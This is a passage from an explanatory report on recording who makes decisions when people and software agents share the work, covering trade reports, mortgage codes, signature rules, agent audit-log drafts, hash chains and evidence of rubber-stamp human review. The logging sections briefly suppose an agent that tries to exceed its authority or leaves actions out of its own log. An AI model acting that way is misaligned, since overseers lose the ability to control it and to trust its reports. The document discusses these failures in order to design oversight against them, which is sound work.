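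Venues must also keep records of orders for at least five years, including orders that never led to a trade. In these records, the rules for people at non-reporting firms are much the same, except that the venue leaves the field blank instead of entering NPEX. Some respondents to the FCA's consultation wanted decision-makers' details dropped for all orders. The FCA refused because it uses these details to link reporting firms' orders with their transaction reports.

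### Trades that pass through several firms

When more than one firm takes part in a purchase, no single report covers all the decisions. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA (2020), gives the example of firm A using an execution algorithm supplied by firm B. Firm A must name its own person or algorithm primarily responsible for *using* B's algorithm. It must not enter the code of B's algorithm, which goes in B's report.

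If B's algorithm then reaches the market through A's membership of the trading venue, A has to send a second report, with NORE in the execution field because nobody at A made the decision at that stage. A single purchase then produces three reports. The first identifies a person or algorithm at A, the second identifies B's algorithm, and the third contains NORE, so a supervisor who read only the third would learn almost nothing about who decided.

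The arrangement depends on B sending a report. ESMA says that A's entries stay the same even if B is not an EU investment firm and has no duty to report the trade. The code identifying the algorithm that handled the order might then not appear in any report. A firm that buys its trading software from outside should keep its own record of what it used.

The new British rules create another gap. Under *conditional single-sided reporting*, a firm that sends an order to another reporting firm can leave the reporting to the recipient if it passes on certain details. These include its client, anyone outside the firm who decided for that client, and its own identity code, but not the person or algorithm in the sending firm that made the investment decision. If Ryan's firm used this arrangement with a broker, the broker's report would identify the firm but not Ryan. The EU's equivalent does require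 the sending firm to pass on the code of whoever made its investment decision.

The EU may also change its system. In July, ESMA (2026) proposed a "report once" approach to replace overlapping reports under several laws. The law firm Linklaters' *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings* gives the second half of 2031 as the earliest date for this, and the next steps depend on changes to EU legislation, according to CMS's *ESMA* (2026). For now, a firm that trades in both London and Paris should plan for two sets of field numbers and codes.

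### A scorecard in the underwriter's place

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures American lenders against losses on certain mortgages. Its records concern loans, so they are closer to the invented lender's problem. Under the main programme, the lender's own underwriter approves the loan for insurance, and the FHA identifies each underwriter by a number.

Lenders put most applications through TOTAL, a scorecard the FHA provides. It evaluates the borrower's credit and returns "accept" or "refer". If the result is "refer", a human underwriter has to assess the application and enter their own number. If it is "accept", the lender enters the code ZFHA in place of a credit underwriter's number.

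A person still takes part in an accepted loan. An underwriter must review the appraisal, the estimate of the property's value, and the record identifies the underwriter for that task. Someone at the lender must also certify that the data entered into the scorecard was sound. The FHA's handbook doesn't allow a lender to accept or deny a loan on the scorecard's assessment alone. Some accepted loans must go back to an underwriter, for example if the file contains information that TOTAL can't evaluate.

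ZFHA therefore shows that a scorecard assessed the borrower's credit, not that the lender approved the loan without any human work. Recording the credit assessment and the appraisal separately is better than having a single box for the decision-maker, because the two tasks need different knowledge. If a loan fails because the house was worth half the stated price, an investigator knows which underwriter to ask. But the code is the same for every accepted loan, so an investigator has to look elsewhere to find which version of the scorecard the lender used.

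The invented lender could use a similar code for its 6,500 automatic approvals. This would be more honest than entering the name of J. Pereira, the head of credit risk, who is accountable for the approval rules but has never seen the applications. The lender should also record the version of the rules, which the FHA's code omits.

American lenders file data on mortgage applications under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, mainly so that regulators and the public can look for discrimination. For each application, most larger lenders give the licence or registration number of the *loan originator*, who dealt with the borrower. They also name any automated underwriting system they used to evaluate the application, and report its result and what they finally did. If several originators worked on the application, the lender reports the one with primary responsibility and can rely on a reasonable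 written policy to decide who that is.

The data doesn't identify the underwriter. If the system recommended approval and the lender refused the loan, a supervisor can see that the decision differed from the recommendation, but not whether a person or another program overrode the system. A supervisor could still use the data to find patterns, such as how often a lender departed from the system's result for different groups of applicants, and then ask for the files.

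### Operators, signatures and audit files

CME Group, which runs several large American futures exchanges, requires an operator identifier with each electronic order. For a manual order, the identifier belongs to the person who entered the order. For an automated order, it identifies the person or team that runs the trading system, and a separate marker shows that the order was automated. If a program starts flooding the market with orders, the exchange needs to reach someone who can stop it quickly, and a code for the algorithm alone would not identify that person.

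European trade reports identify the algorithm but not the person running it. The exchange's identifier leads to the people, but one team may run several programs, so it doesn't always identify the program. The invented lender needs to identify both the program and the people. But if a refusal named its operator, D. Hall, without stating the role, a reader might think that Hall had decided the case.

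In American drug regulation, section 11.50 of title 21 of the federal regulations covers certain signed electronic records, such as a record of how a company made a batch of medicine. Each signature must come with the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the signature's meaning, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. When two people sign the same page, readers can therefore tell the author from the person who approved it.

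The lender could easily adopt this practice of stating what a signature means. "H. Lindqvist, 14 April, 11:20" might mean that Lindqvist read the file, agreed with the drafting agent or only released the letter. Adding "decided to refuse" makes clear what she meant by signing, though it doesn't prove that she read the payslips.

Under the same regulations, an electronic signature belongs to one individual, and nobody else may use it. A software agent can't have one. If an agent wrote most of a batch record and an employee signed it as the author, the signature would meet the format requirements but misrepresent who did most of the work.

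American and international auditing standards both require the file for an audit to show who performed the work and when they finished it, and who reviewed it and when. The international standard also requires the file to show the extent of the review. This would be useful at the invented lender, because "reviewed by T. Moreau" could mean that Moreau reopened every document in a case or only checked the final letter.

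These standards are written for readers who were not present at the audit. The American one requires enough detail for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand the work and find out who did it. A lender could test its decision records the same way by giving ten to an underwriter from another office and asking who decided each case. But audit files have no standard place to name a program. If an agent compares 5,000 invoices with the accounts and an employee pastes the results into the file, the employee may appear as the person who performed the work.

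### What the formats leave out

The main differences are easier to see side by side:

| Record | How a person appears | How a program appears | What the format can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK trade reports, filed after each trade | Personal code; from 2028, NPEX in some UK reports by venues | Algorithm's code | A second decision-maker in the same firm, or advice from a program |
| FHA mortgage insurance record, filed for each loan | Underwriter's number, separately for credit and appraisal | ZFHA in place of the credit underwriter | The scorecard's version |
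| US mortgage disclosure data, filed each year | Originator's number | Name and result of the underwriting system | Who made the final decision |
| CME futures order, sent to the exchange | Operator's identifier | Marker for an automated order | Which of a team's programs placed the order |
| Signature on a US drug record, kept for inspection | Name, time and meaning | No signature of its own | How much of the signed work a program did |
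| Audit file, kept by the auditor | Who did and who reviewed the work, with dates | No standard place | Whether software did work entered under a person's name |

None of these formats works well for a decision that a person and a program made together. If the invented lender used the trade report's single field, its monthly data would show 6,500 decisions by the approval rules and 3,500 by underwriters. The drafting agent, which made a recommendation in all 3,500 of the underwriters' cases, wouldn't appear, and the data wouldn't show how often the underwriters overrode it.

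The trade report's format could accommodate several decision-makers, since it already lets a firm repeat the buyer's details when several people buy through a joint account. Regulators could allow this, but there are good reasons not to. The FCA estimates that firms already spend £493 million a year on these reports in Britain, and each additional person means more sensitive data to collect and check. A single name also gives an investigator somebody to call first. If a firm could list everyone involved in a trade, it might name twelve people and leave the regulator to work out which of them mattered.

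The case for recording only one name is much weaker for a firm's own records. The lender has only 3,500 referred cases a month and already holds its employees' details. It could enter both Lindqvist and the drafting agent, and follow the drug regulation in stating what each entry means, so that the record says the agent "recommended refusal" and Lindqvist "decided to refuse". This would show the role each played, but not whether Lindqvist would have refused the loan without the recommendation. The lender can find that out only by testing how decisions change when the agent's advice changes.

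## Designing the record of a single decision

The record of a loan decision should answer the questions a supervisor is likely to ask: which actor did what and when, in which role, under whose authority, after seeing what information, and with what effect. Several actors work on a referred loan, and the answers differ for each, so the lender should keep one entry per step and link the entries by a case number.

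| Question | What to record | What goes wrong with a vaguer entry |
|---|---|---|
| Which actor? | One person or one program, marked as such, with the program's version | "System" or "underwriting team" identifies nobody |
| In which role? | The role the actor had in this step | A job title may have changed since |
| Under whose authority? | The row of the assignment register in force at that moment | An account's permissions don't show what the lender allowed |
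| Having seen what? | The documents, figures and recommendations the actor received or opened | A list of the whole file includes pages nobody opened |
| Did what? | A specific verb, such as proposed, corrected, decided or checked | "Processed" could mean any of these |
| When? | The start and end of the step | One time for the whole case hides the order of events |
| With what effect? | What changed as a result, such as a referral or a letter | A recommendation and a decision can both read "decline" |

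The entry doesn't need to repeat the accountable person's name, because the register row supplies it.

The hardest field to fill in truthfully is what the actor saw. Software can log that it displayed a payslip to Lindqvist for 40 seconds, but not that she read it. The entry should therefore use the word "opened", not "considered".

### Why the role belongs to the step

*PROV DM*, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, is a general model for recording how something came about. Its three basic elements are *entities*, which are things such as documents and figures; *activities*, which are the steps; and *agents*, which bear some responsibility for a step. An agent can be a person, an organisation or running software, so the word means roughly what "actor" means at the lender.

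An *association* links an agent to an activity. It can include the agent's role in that activity and a *plan*, such as the instructions the agent followed. A separate link records that one agent acted on behalf of another. In W3C's notation, part of a loan decision might look like this:

```
agent(lindqvist, [prov:type='prov:Person'])
agent(drafting-agent, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
wasAssociatedWith(draft-4471, drafting-agent, instructions-12,
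                  [prov:role="drafter"])
wasAssociatedWith(decide-4471, lindqvist, -,
                  [prov:role="underwriter"])
actedOnBehalfOf(drafting-agent, lindqvist, draft-4471)
```

The first two lines describe the actors. Their roles appear only in the associations, which tie each actor to one step of case 4471.

Storing the role with the step prevents a common error, in which old records become wrong when someone changes jobs. Suppose T. Moreau was an underwriter until February and became the reviewer in March. If the lender's database stores the role with the person, Moreau's January refusals will now look like a reviewer's work. Storing the role with the step also lets the lender check whether the same actor proposed and approved a particular loan, which a list of job titles can't show.

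Members of the W3C working group discussed defining a role as a function "with respect to an activity". They were less sure what a role would mean on the link between two agents. If the drafting agent acts for Lindqvist, a role recorded on the link between them could be hers or the agent's. The lender can avoid this ambiguity by recording each one's role in their own step and none on the link.

The model has gaps that the lender has to fill. The role is optional, and so is the label that distinguishes a person from a program. An association can state a plan without any agent, in which case readers must assume that an unnamed agent existed. W3C deliberately leaves open how much responsibility each agent in a chain bears. As with access tokens, the lender needs the register to find that R. Adeyemi is the person accountable for the drafting agent.

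### The Decision Event Schema

W3C designed its model to trace things of any kind, and it has no fields for overrides or for a model's confidence. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, proposes a format made for automated decisions, the Decision Event Schema (DES). Each record has up to six groups of fields:

- *decision context*: the inputs, their sources and versions, and what triggered the decision;
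- *decision logic*: the model, rules or policy used, and the output;
- *decision boundary*: earlier decisions that fed into this one, and systems that will use the result;
- *decision quality indicators*: confidence, missing data and the level of risk;
- *human override record*: whether a person changed the output, and the details if so;
- *temporal metadata*: the time, the record's place in the sequence, and data for detecting later changes.

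Every record must contain ten fields, none of which identifies an actor: the schema version, the decision's identifier and type, the type of logic, the output, whether an override occurred, the time, a sequence number, the hash chain (used to detect changes) and the evidence tier.

The *evidence tier* states how much the record contains. A lightweight record has little beyond the compulsory fields and takes 200 to 500 bytes. A sampled record adds context and abbreviated logic, at 2 to 5 kilobytes, and a full record has all six groups, at 5 to 20 kilobytes. Solozobov introduced the tiers because some systems make so many decisions per second that full records would slow them down. The invented lender makes only 10,000 decisions a month. At 20 kilobytes each, full records of these would take up about 200 megabytes. Even the slowest method in the paper, which Solozobov estimates could handle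 at least three full records a second, would process them in under an hour. These estimates come from other systems' published speeds, not from a trial of DES, but they leave a wide margin. The lender therefore has no good reason to use the lightweight tier, which can leave out which model or rule produced the output.

Once the software has computed a record's hash, nobody may edit the record. Later information, such as whether the borrower repaid, goes into a new record that refers to the original.

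The schema handles roles less well. It has a field for an actor's role only inside the human override record, with operator, supervisor and auditor as examples. Models, policies and systems have identifiers but no role field. A record could therefore show that the drafting agent produced "decline" without showing whether that output was a recommendation or the decision itself.

The rules for naming people leave a more serious gap. If Lindqvist overrides the agent, DES requires her identity, her reason, the time and both outputs. If she confirms a proposed refusal, and the lender logs it as a model's output with no override, DES doesn't require her name. Yet these confirmed refusals are where the lender most needs evidence that a person took part.

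The lender can close this gap by logging the agent's recommendation and Lindqvist's decision as separate events. Lindqvist's event would have the logic type `human_decision`, for which DES requires the person's details and a reason, even in a lightweight record. Her event can refer to the agent's as an earlier decision that contributed to it. The lender would still have to add the agent's role and a reference to the register.

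*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) assesses how much of the schema different kinds of system can fill in. Rule engines can fill in five of the six groups by construction, whereas systems of cooperating agents cannot fully fill in any. Solozobov, who designed the schema, reached these results by analysis rather than a trial on working systems, but they fit the lender's situation. The 6,500 automatic approvals follow written rules and are easy to document, so most of the design work is needed for the 3,500 referred cases, which involve agents.

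### Whether a log can answer the questions

*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tested whether a detailed log is enough to answer questions about a decision. It used 64 synthetic cases, which combined eight kinds of agent record with eight conditions. One condition left the record complete, and the other seven removed or altered something, such as the policy that applied or the evidence that somebody had delegated authority to the agent. For each case, the benchmark checked whether the record was enough to establish who acted, on whose authority, under which policy and on what basis.

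Two simple checks each wrongly passed 48 of the 64 cases, or 75%. One accepted any record containing a trace of the agent's activity, and the other accepted any record in a valid format. A third simple check, which looked for an entry in a signed or linked ledger, wrongly passed half the cases. All three accepted every case in which the evidence of delegated authority was missing.

Those percentages depend heavily on how Solozobov built the cases, so they don't show how often real logs fall short. Only eight of the 64 records were complete, so a check that accepted everything would have been wrong 87.5% of the time. Two stricter checks, one of which applied a separate validator to each kind of record, passed only the eight complete cases. Solozobov's own scoring program also passed only those eight, but it scored individual properties correctly just 56.25% of the time. It did worst on records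 that gave conflicting identities, where it was correct 25% of the time. An investigator would face such a record if the drafting agent worked under Lindqvist's login.

*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) applied a similar method to six existing formats for agent records, including those of Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Completeness scores ranged from 42.9% to 85.7%. All six examples showed the agent's final action, and five identified the operator. Three did not record the policy or rules that applied, and none exposed the model's reasoning.

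This was a small pilot, with one hand-made example per format and one person classifying them, so the lender shouldn't use it to rank suppliers. It does suggest what to check before buying. If a supplier's log leaves out the policy, the lender will have to store the drafting agent's instructions itself. Neither study checked for the actor's role, so a record could do well in both and still not show whether Lindqvist decided a case or reviewed it afterwards.

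### Log formats for software agents

Developers have brought several competing proposals to the IETF. The IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request for a meeting about a possible working group, lists a data model for records among the things needed. For now there are only individual drafts, which anyone can submit. One of them, *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), which expired on 24 November, included a package of records for regulators to inspect.

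*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a log with twelve mandatory fields, including the agent's identifier and version, the type of action and the outcome. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), the September revision of the draft that matched roles to technical terms, proposes separate records for conversations, actions, delegations and permission changes. It defines a role as "a function, not a deployment unit", which agrees with W3C's approach, but its sample records have no field for roles.

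| Format | When it names a person | How it identifies a program | Where a role can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| W3C's model | Optional | Identifier, with an optional type | On the link between actor and step |
| DES | When a person decides or overrides | Identifier of the model, policy or system | Only in the override record |
| Sharif's draft | Optional, when a person intervenes | Identifier and version, in every record | Only in place of the person's identifier |
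| Kühlewind and Birkholz's samples | When a person acts, or an agent acts for them | Identifier, marked as an agent | No field |

Sharif recommends a pseudonym or a role in place of the person's real name. A pseudonym works well if the lender can trace it, but a role doesn't identify the person, because seven people at the lender are underwriters.

The drafts are more useful on the timing of records. Sharif's March version didn't specify whether the log entry had to come before or after the action, so an agent could act first, write the log later, and still comply. The August revision requires a record before a high-risk system takes certain actions, such as sending a message or changing a database. A second record, with the result, should follow. At the lender, the database would log its permission to send a refusal before the letter went out.

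*Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026) argues for recording each decision to allow or block an action, because a log of completed actions omits blocked ones. Suppose the drafting agent tries to write "declined" in the decision field and the database rejects the attempt. No applicant is affected, but the operator should know that the agent tried to exceed its authority.

B also points out that two matching records don't prove which event came first. The letter system and Lindqvist's entry may both show a refusal even if a fault sent the letter before she opened the file. Comparing the two clocks helps only if both are reliable. It is better to create an unpredictable, single-use code when Lindqvist decides. If the letter system can't send a refusal without that code, and stores it with the letter, the letter must have come after her decision. The code also has to expire,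 or an old decision could authorise a letter months later.

An agent that writes its own log could leave out some of its actions. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that such a log can be useful but argue that it can't settle a dispute with an outsider. The lender should therefore have the database and the document store log what the agents do. This protects the record against a faulty agent, but not against the lender, which runs all these systems. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design doesn't solve the problem of collusion across all the roles.

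### Logging and retention duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. For credit scoring, the article doesn't require the log to name whoever decides a case, so a log could comply without mentioning Lindqvist.

The Act is more specific about systems that use biometrics to identify people remotely. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, and which input led to a match. They must also identify the people who verified the result, so that a supervisor can check who carried out the two-person confirmation.

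Under Article 19, providers must keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers, such as the lender. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep these logs with the other documents that financial services law requires.

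Like the oversight duties, these apply to credit scoring from December 2027. The technical proposals don't describe them entirely reliably. Solozobov describes the required logs as tamper-resistant, but the passage quoted from Article 12 requires only automatic recording. Sharif still gives August 2026 as the starting date and attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12.

Six months is short for a loan, and other laws often require longer. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the federal law against credit discrimination, requires lenders to keep consumer loan applications and the information they used to evaluate them for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. The usual period for business credit is 12 months. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires US brokers to keep their main transaction records for six years and records of individual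 orders for three. EU investment firms must keep data on their orders and transactions for five years.

The American securities rule also lets a broker either store electronic records in a form that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail of every change and deletion, with the time and, where applicable, the identity of the individual responsible. The lender isn't a broker, but an audit trail like this would suit its decision records.

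Data protection law limits how long the lender may hold personal data, so it can't keep everything forever. It could keep records of refused applications until the time for complaints and legal claims has passed, and records of approved loans for a similar period after repayment. The lender has to keep the material that a decision record refers to for as long as the record itself, because a reference to "instructions 12" is of little use if it has deleted the text.

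### Making later changes visible

A *hash chain* links each record to the one before it, so a later change to one record affects every record that follows. Real chains use a hash function such as SHA-256, whose codes have 64 characters, but a toy version with two-digit codes shows the principle. It computes each new code by multiplying the previous code by 3, adding the number in the new record, and keeping the last two digits. The first record uses 0 as the previous code.

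| Entry | Number | Original code | Code if someone changes the income to 2,610 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, in hundredths | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Monthly income | 2,160 | 34 | 84 |
| Loan amount | 12,000 | 02 | 52 |

For the second entry, 58 × 3 + 2,160 = 2,334, so the code is 34. Secretly changing the income also changes the code for the loan amount, even though the loan amount is the same. With only 100 possible codes, a forger could easily find another income that gives 34. With SHA-256, finding a different record that gives the same code is practically impossible.

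In Sharif's format, each record contains the hash of the complete previous record. Software has to write the previous record in a standard form before hashing it, because the same fields in a different order would produce a different hash.

A chain doesn't protect against someone who can rewrite all of it. An employee with full control of the database could change the income and then recalculate every later code. To make such a change detectable, the lender can send the last code of each day to an outside auditor or a timestamping service. The auditor doesn't see any loan data but can later tell whether the lender's chain still leads to the same code. Neither the chain nor the outside copy would reveal an entry that was wrong from the start, such as an income that the intake agent misread from a payslip.

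People therefore need a way to correct entries without editing them. If Lindqvist selects the wrong reason for a refusal, she should add an entry that refers to the old one and gives the right reason, her name and the time. The software can show staff the new entry by default, but an inspector must be able to see both.

### Protecting staff and applicants

Detailed records also allow close surveillance of employees. A manager could use the recorded time of every step to rank the seven underwriters by speed, and a supplier repairing the system might see who made which mistakes. The lender can reduce this risk with pseudonyms. Lindqvist appears in the decision records as `U-27`, and a separate table, the key, links `U-27` to her name. The compliance department holds the key, and the lender logs each use of it.

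Pseudonyms don't make the records anonymous. In a team of seven, colleagues can identify someone by matching a week's gap in the records to a holiday. The records remain personal data under European law, so the lender still has to limit who sees them and for what purpose. It also has to keep the key for as long as it keeps the records. If the personnel department deletes Lindqvist's row when she leaves, an investigator will know that `U-27` made the decision but not whom to ask.

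Sharif prohibits applicants' raw inputs in the log and stores their hashes instead, on the ground that nobody can reverse a hash. This is risky for simple values, because someone who has the hash of a monthly income can hash every whole number from 0 to 10,000 and find the match in moments. The lender should at least mix a secret random value into each hash.

A hash also can't show what an actor saw. It can confirm that a payslip is the one Lindqvist opened, but only if somebody still has the payslip. Solozobov recommends encrypting inputs that authorised auditors must be able to read. The lender could encrypt each applicant's documents with a separate key and put only a reference and a protected hash in the decision record. When it no longer has to keep the documents, it can destroy the applicant's key, which makes them unreadable but leaves the hash chain intact.

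If the lender has to erase a whole record, Sharif proposes replacing it with a *tombstone*, which gives the time of and reason for the deletion and keeps the original hash so that software can still check the rest of the chain. Someone could misuse a tombstone to hide an embarrassing decision, but the deletion would be visible.

### One loan, recorded in full

Suppose someone applies to the invented lender for a €12,000 loan on 14 April. A higher score means a lower risk. The lender's rules refer an application to an underwriter if it scores from 0.45 to 0.70 or if the loan is above the €10,000 limit. Applications that score below 0.45 also go to an underwriter. The intake agent misreads a blurred payslip and enters a monthly income of €2,160 instead of €2,610.

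The table shows the entries with the underwriter's and reviewer's pseudonyms already replaced by their names. Each authority comes from the assignment register.

| When | Actor | Role | Authority and accountable person | Had or opened | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Apr, 10:29–10:31 | `intake-agent`, release 3.1, instructions 7 | Intake | Gather documents; L. Brandt | Application, payslip, bank statements | Entered income as €2,160 | File ready for scoring |
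| 14 Apr, 10:32 | `risk-model`, version 4.2 | Scoring | Score only; J. Pereira | Intake agent's figures | Calculated a score of 0.58 | Score sent to the rules |
| 14 Apr, 10:32 | `approval-rules`, version 9 | Automatic approval | Approve up to €10,000; J. Pereira | Score and loan amount | Referred the case: score in band, amount over limit | Case assigned to Lindqvist |
| 14 Apr, 10:51–10:52 | `drafting-agent`, release 5.0, instructions 12, for Lindqvist | Drafting | Recommend only; R. Adeyemi | File and score | Proposed decline: income too low for the repayments | None until an underwriter decides |
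| 14 Apr, 11:16–11:28 | H. Lindqvist | Underwriter | Decide loans up to €25,000; H. Lindqvist | Payslip, bank statements, score, proposal | Corrected income to €2,610 | New figure added, old one kept; no new score |
| 14 Apr, 11:28–11:34 | H. Lindqvist | Underwriter | Decide loans up to €25,000; H. Lindqvist | Corrected file and proposal | Decided to approve €12,000, overriding the proposal | Offer sent at 11:36 |
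| 23 Apr, 14:05–14:25 | T. Moreau | Reviewer, after the decision | Examine and reopen cases; T. Moreau | All entries, original payslip | Confirmed the correction | Approval unchanged; error reported to Brandt |

An inspector can see from these entries that the wrong income affected both the score and the agent's proposal. Lindqvist approved the loan without a new score because the lender requires someone else to authorise a second attempt. Anyone who later studies how well the model predicts defaults should know that this 0.58 was based on the wrong income.

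Lindqvist changed a figure and then approved the loan herself. Berg, Puri and Rocholl found loan officers doing much the same thing to get bad applications past a cut-off. The payslip supports Lindqvist's change, but Moreau could check this only because the record kept both figures and a reference to the payslip. The lender might reasonably send the reviewer every approval that follows such a correction, instead of a sample.

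If the lender replaced instructions 12 at 11:00 that morning, as in the earlier example, the separate times also show that the agent made its proposal under the old version and Lindqvist decided after the change.

Most of this record takes no staff time, because the software can fill in the actors, versions, register rows and times. Lindqvist has to enter the corrected income and explain her decision. If the explanation takes a minute, that is about 7% of the 14.4 minutes she has for an average case, so she shouldn't have to type anything the lender's systems already hold.

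## Testing whether the recorded person made the decision

H. Lindqvist did some of the work on the €12,000 loan, because the record shows that she corrected the applicant's income against the payslip. When an underwriter confirms a refusal drafted by the agent, the entry can look the same whether she spent ten minutes on the file or clicked "confirm" after a glance. The lender therefore has to test whether its underwriters make the decisions recorded under their names.

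### Doctors who signed refusals in batches

In March 2023 the American news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on how the health insurer Cigna refused certain claims. Cigna kept a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for each diagnosis. A system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, picked out claims that didn't match the list, and company doctors signed the refusals in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters. Internal documents showed that the doctors refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

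Cigna sent one patient, himself a physician, a letter refusing to pay for a $350 vitamin D test because it was not medically necessary. The medical director who signed the letter had rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and the patient got his money only after an outside reviewer overruled both doctors, seven months after the test.

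Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. Hilton (2025) reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that Cigna told a trade publication that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm" and that nobody loses care, because the review happens after treatment. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an algorithm. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), its lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal.

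This defence has some merit, because a doctor needs little time to check a claim that either matches the list or doesn't. But the doctor then contributes very little, and the decision belongs mostly to whoever wrote the list.

The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. On a motion to dismiss, the court had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish how long the doctors took.

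The court dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits. It also held that three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge the use of PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had testified that every PxDx refusal produces a particular kind of letter, and that no such letters existed for these three. They had no evidence to rebut this. Patients can't see how the insurer processes claims, so the court relied on Cigna's own records to determine which process had handled theirs.

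The lawsuit continues on the remaining claims, alongside a similar one in Connecticut, but no trial has yet tested the 1.2-second figure. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The parties proposed that the plaintiffs apply by 29 October to represent a wider class of patients, and that written arguments on the application continue until March 2027.

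### Recruiters who read only the promising applications

The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, found a less extreme version of the problem in recruitment. More than 30 employers contributed to its report *Recruitment rewired* (2026), and their tools commonly gave each candidate a score for "fit". Hiring managers saw the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand, so the employers believed that people were making the decisions.

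The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains that the regulator often disagreed because it frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. In its main case study, a tool labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but reads the green applications and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked a button each time.

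According to the ICO's *Key findings*, the regulator didn't examine what happened to candidates, so the evidence can't show how many good applicants the managers missed. The regulator says the conflict between efficiency and human involvement was most noticeable when employers rejected people. A good average across all cases could therefore hide the problem, so the invented lender should test its 1,500 proposed refusals separately.

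According to the ICO, an employer that finds this pattern can either involve a person meaningfully in every decision about a candidate, or accept that a program is deciding and give candidates the legal safeguards.

### Experiments on human reviewers

Automation bias, or over-reliance on a program, leads to two kinds of mistake. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that audit software, sets out the usual distinction. People make *errors of commission* when they follow wrong advice, and *errors of omission* when they miss a problem that the program didn't flag. At the lender, Lindqvist would make an error of commission if she refused a good applicant because the agent recommended it, and an error of omission if she overlooked a forged payslip that the agent had accepted.

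The most relevant experiment for lending comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and is reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and decide how much of a small loan to repay. They used the results to train models that predicted how applicants would perform. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, while the "fair" ones left them out.

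The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. They earned more if they picked applicants who performed well. The researchers warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

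The warning made little difference, since the professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. Those who used the generic model, which favoured men, were biased as a group against women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender difference but not the nationality bias.

These reviewers often overrode the model rather than simply confirming what they saw. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model. Their own preferences influenced their choices as much with the AI as without it, so their overrides didn't prevent discrimination. The stakes were only a few euros and the applicants were described by short lists of characteristics, so an underwriter with a full file might do better.

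Work on generative AI suggests that people may defer much more. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring experiment in which people chose the candidates favoured by a racially biased AI up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, they selected candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the opinions in its output, both in what they wrote and in what they believed. *Trusting the Tool* also cites recent research in which fluent help from a language model left people feeling they understood a subject when they had learned least. The drafting agent's explanations could have the same effect if underwriters read them before reading the file.

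Reviewers' tendency to defer thus varies a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report* suggests that it depends on the task, the interface and whether the reviewer is accountable for the result. The lender therefore has to test its own underwriters on its own cases and can't rely on a percentage from somebody else's experiment.

### Does requiring a reviewer make things worse?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that a reviewer who doesn't work as intended is worse than useless. Green cites evidence that people don't reliably prevent harm from algorithms. A policy that promises somebody will override the mistakes therefore gives "the appearance of quality control" and makes a flawed system easier to adopt. The organisation can also escape accountability for the harm that follows. Green wrote about governments, but the argument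 also fits the complaint against Cigna, in which a doctor's signature made a mismatch between two codes look like a clinical judgement.

Gaudeul and colleagues share much of this pessimism about individual reviewers but would redesign the reviewers' task. The professionals they interviewed wanted guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether past decisions had been right. The researchers also suggest reviewing the overrides for bias and asking people to judge only what a person alone can judge. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary by their colleagues at the EU Policy Lab, calls for an integrated system of oversight instead of relying on individuals.

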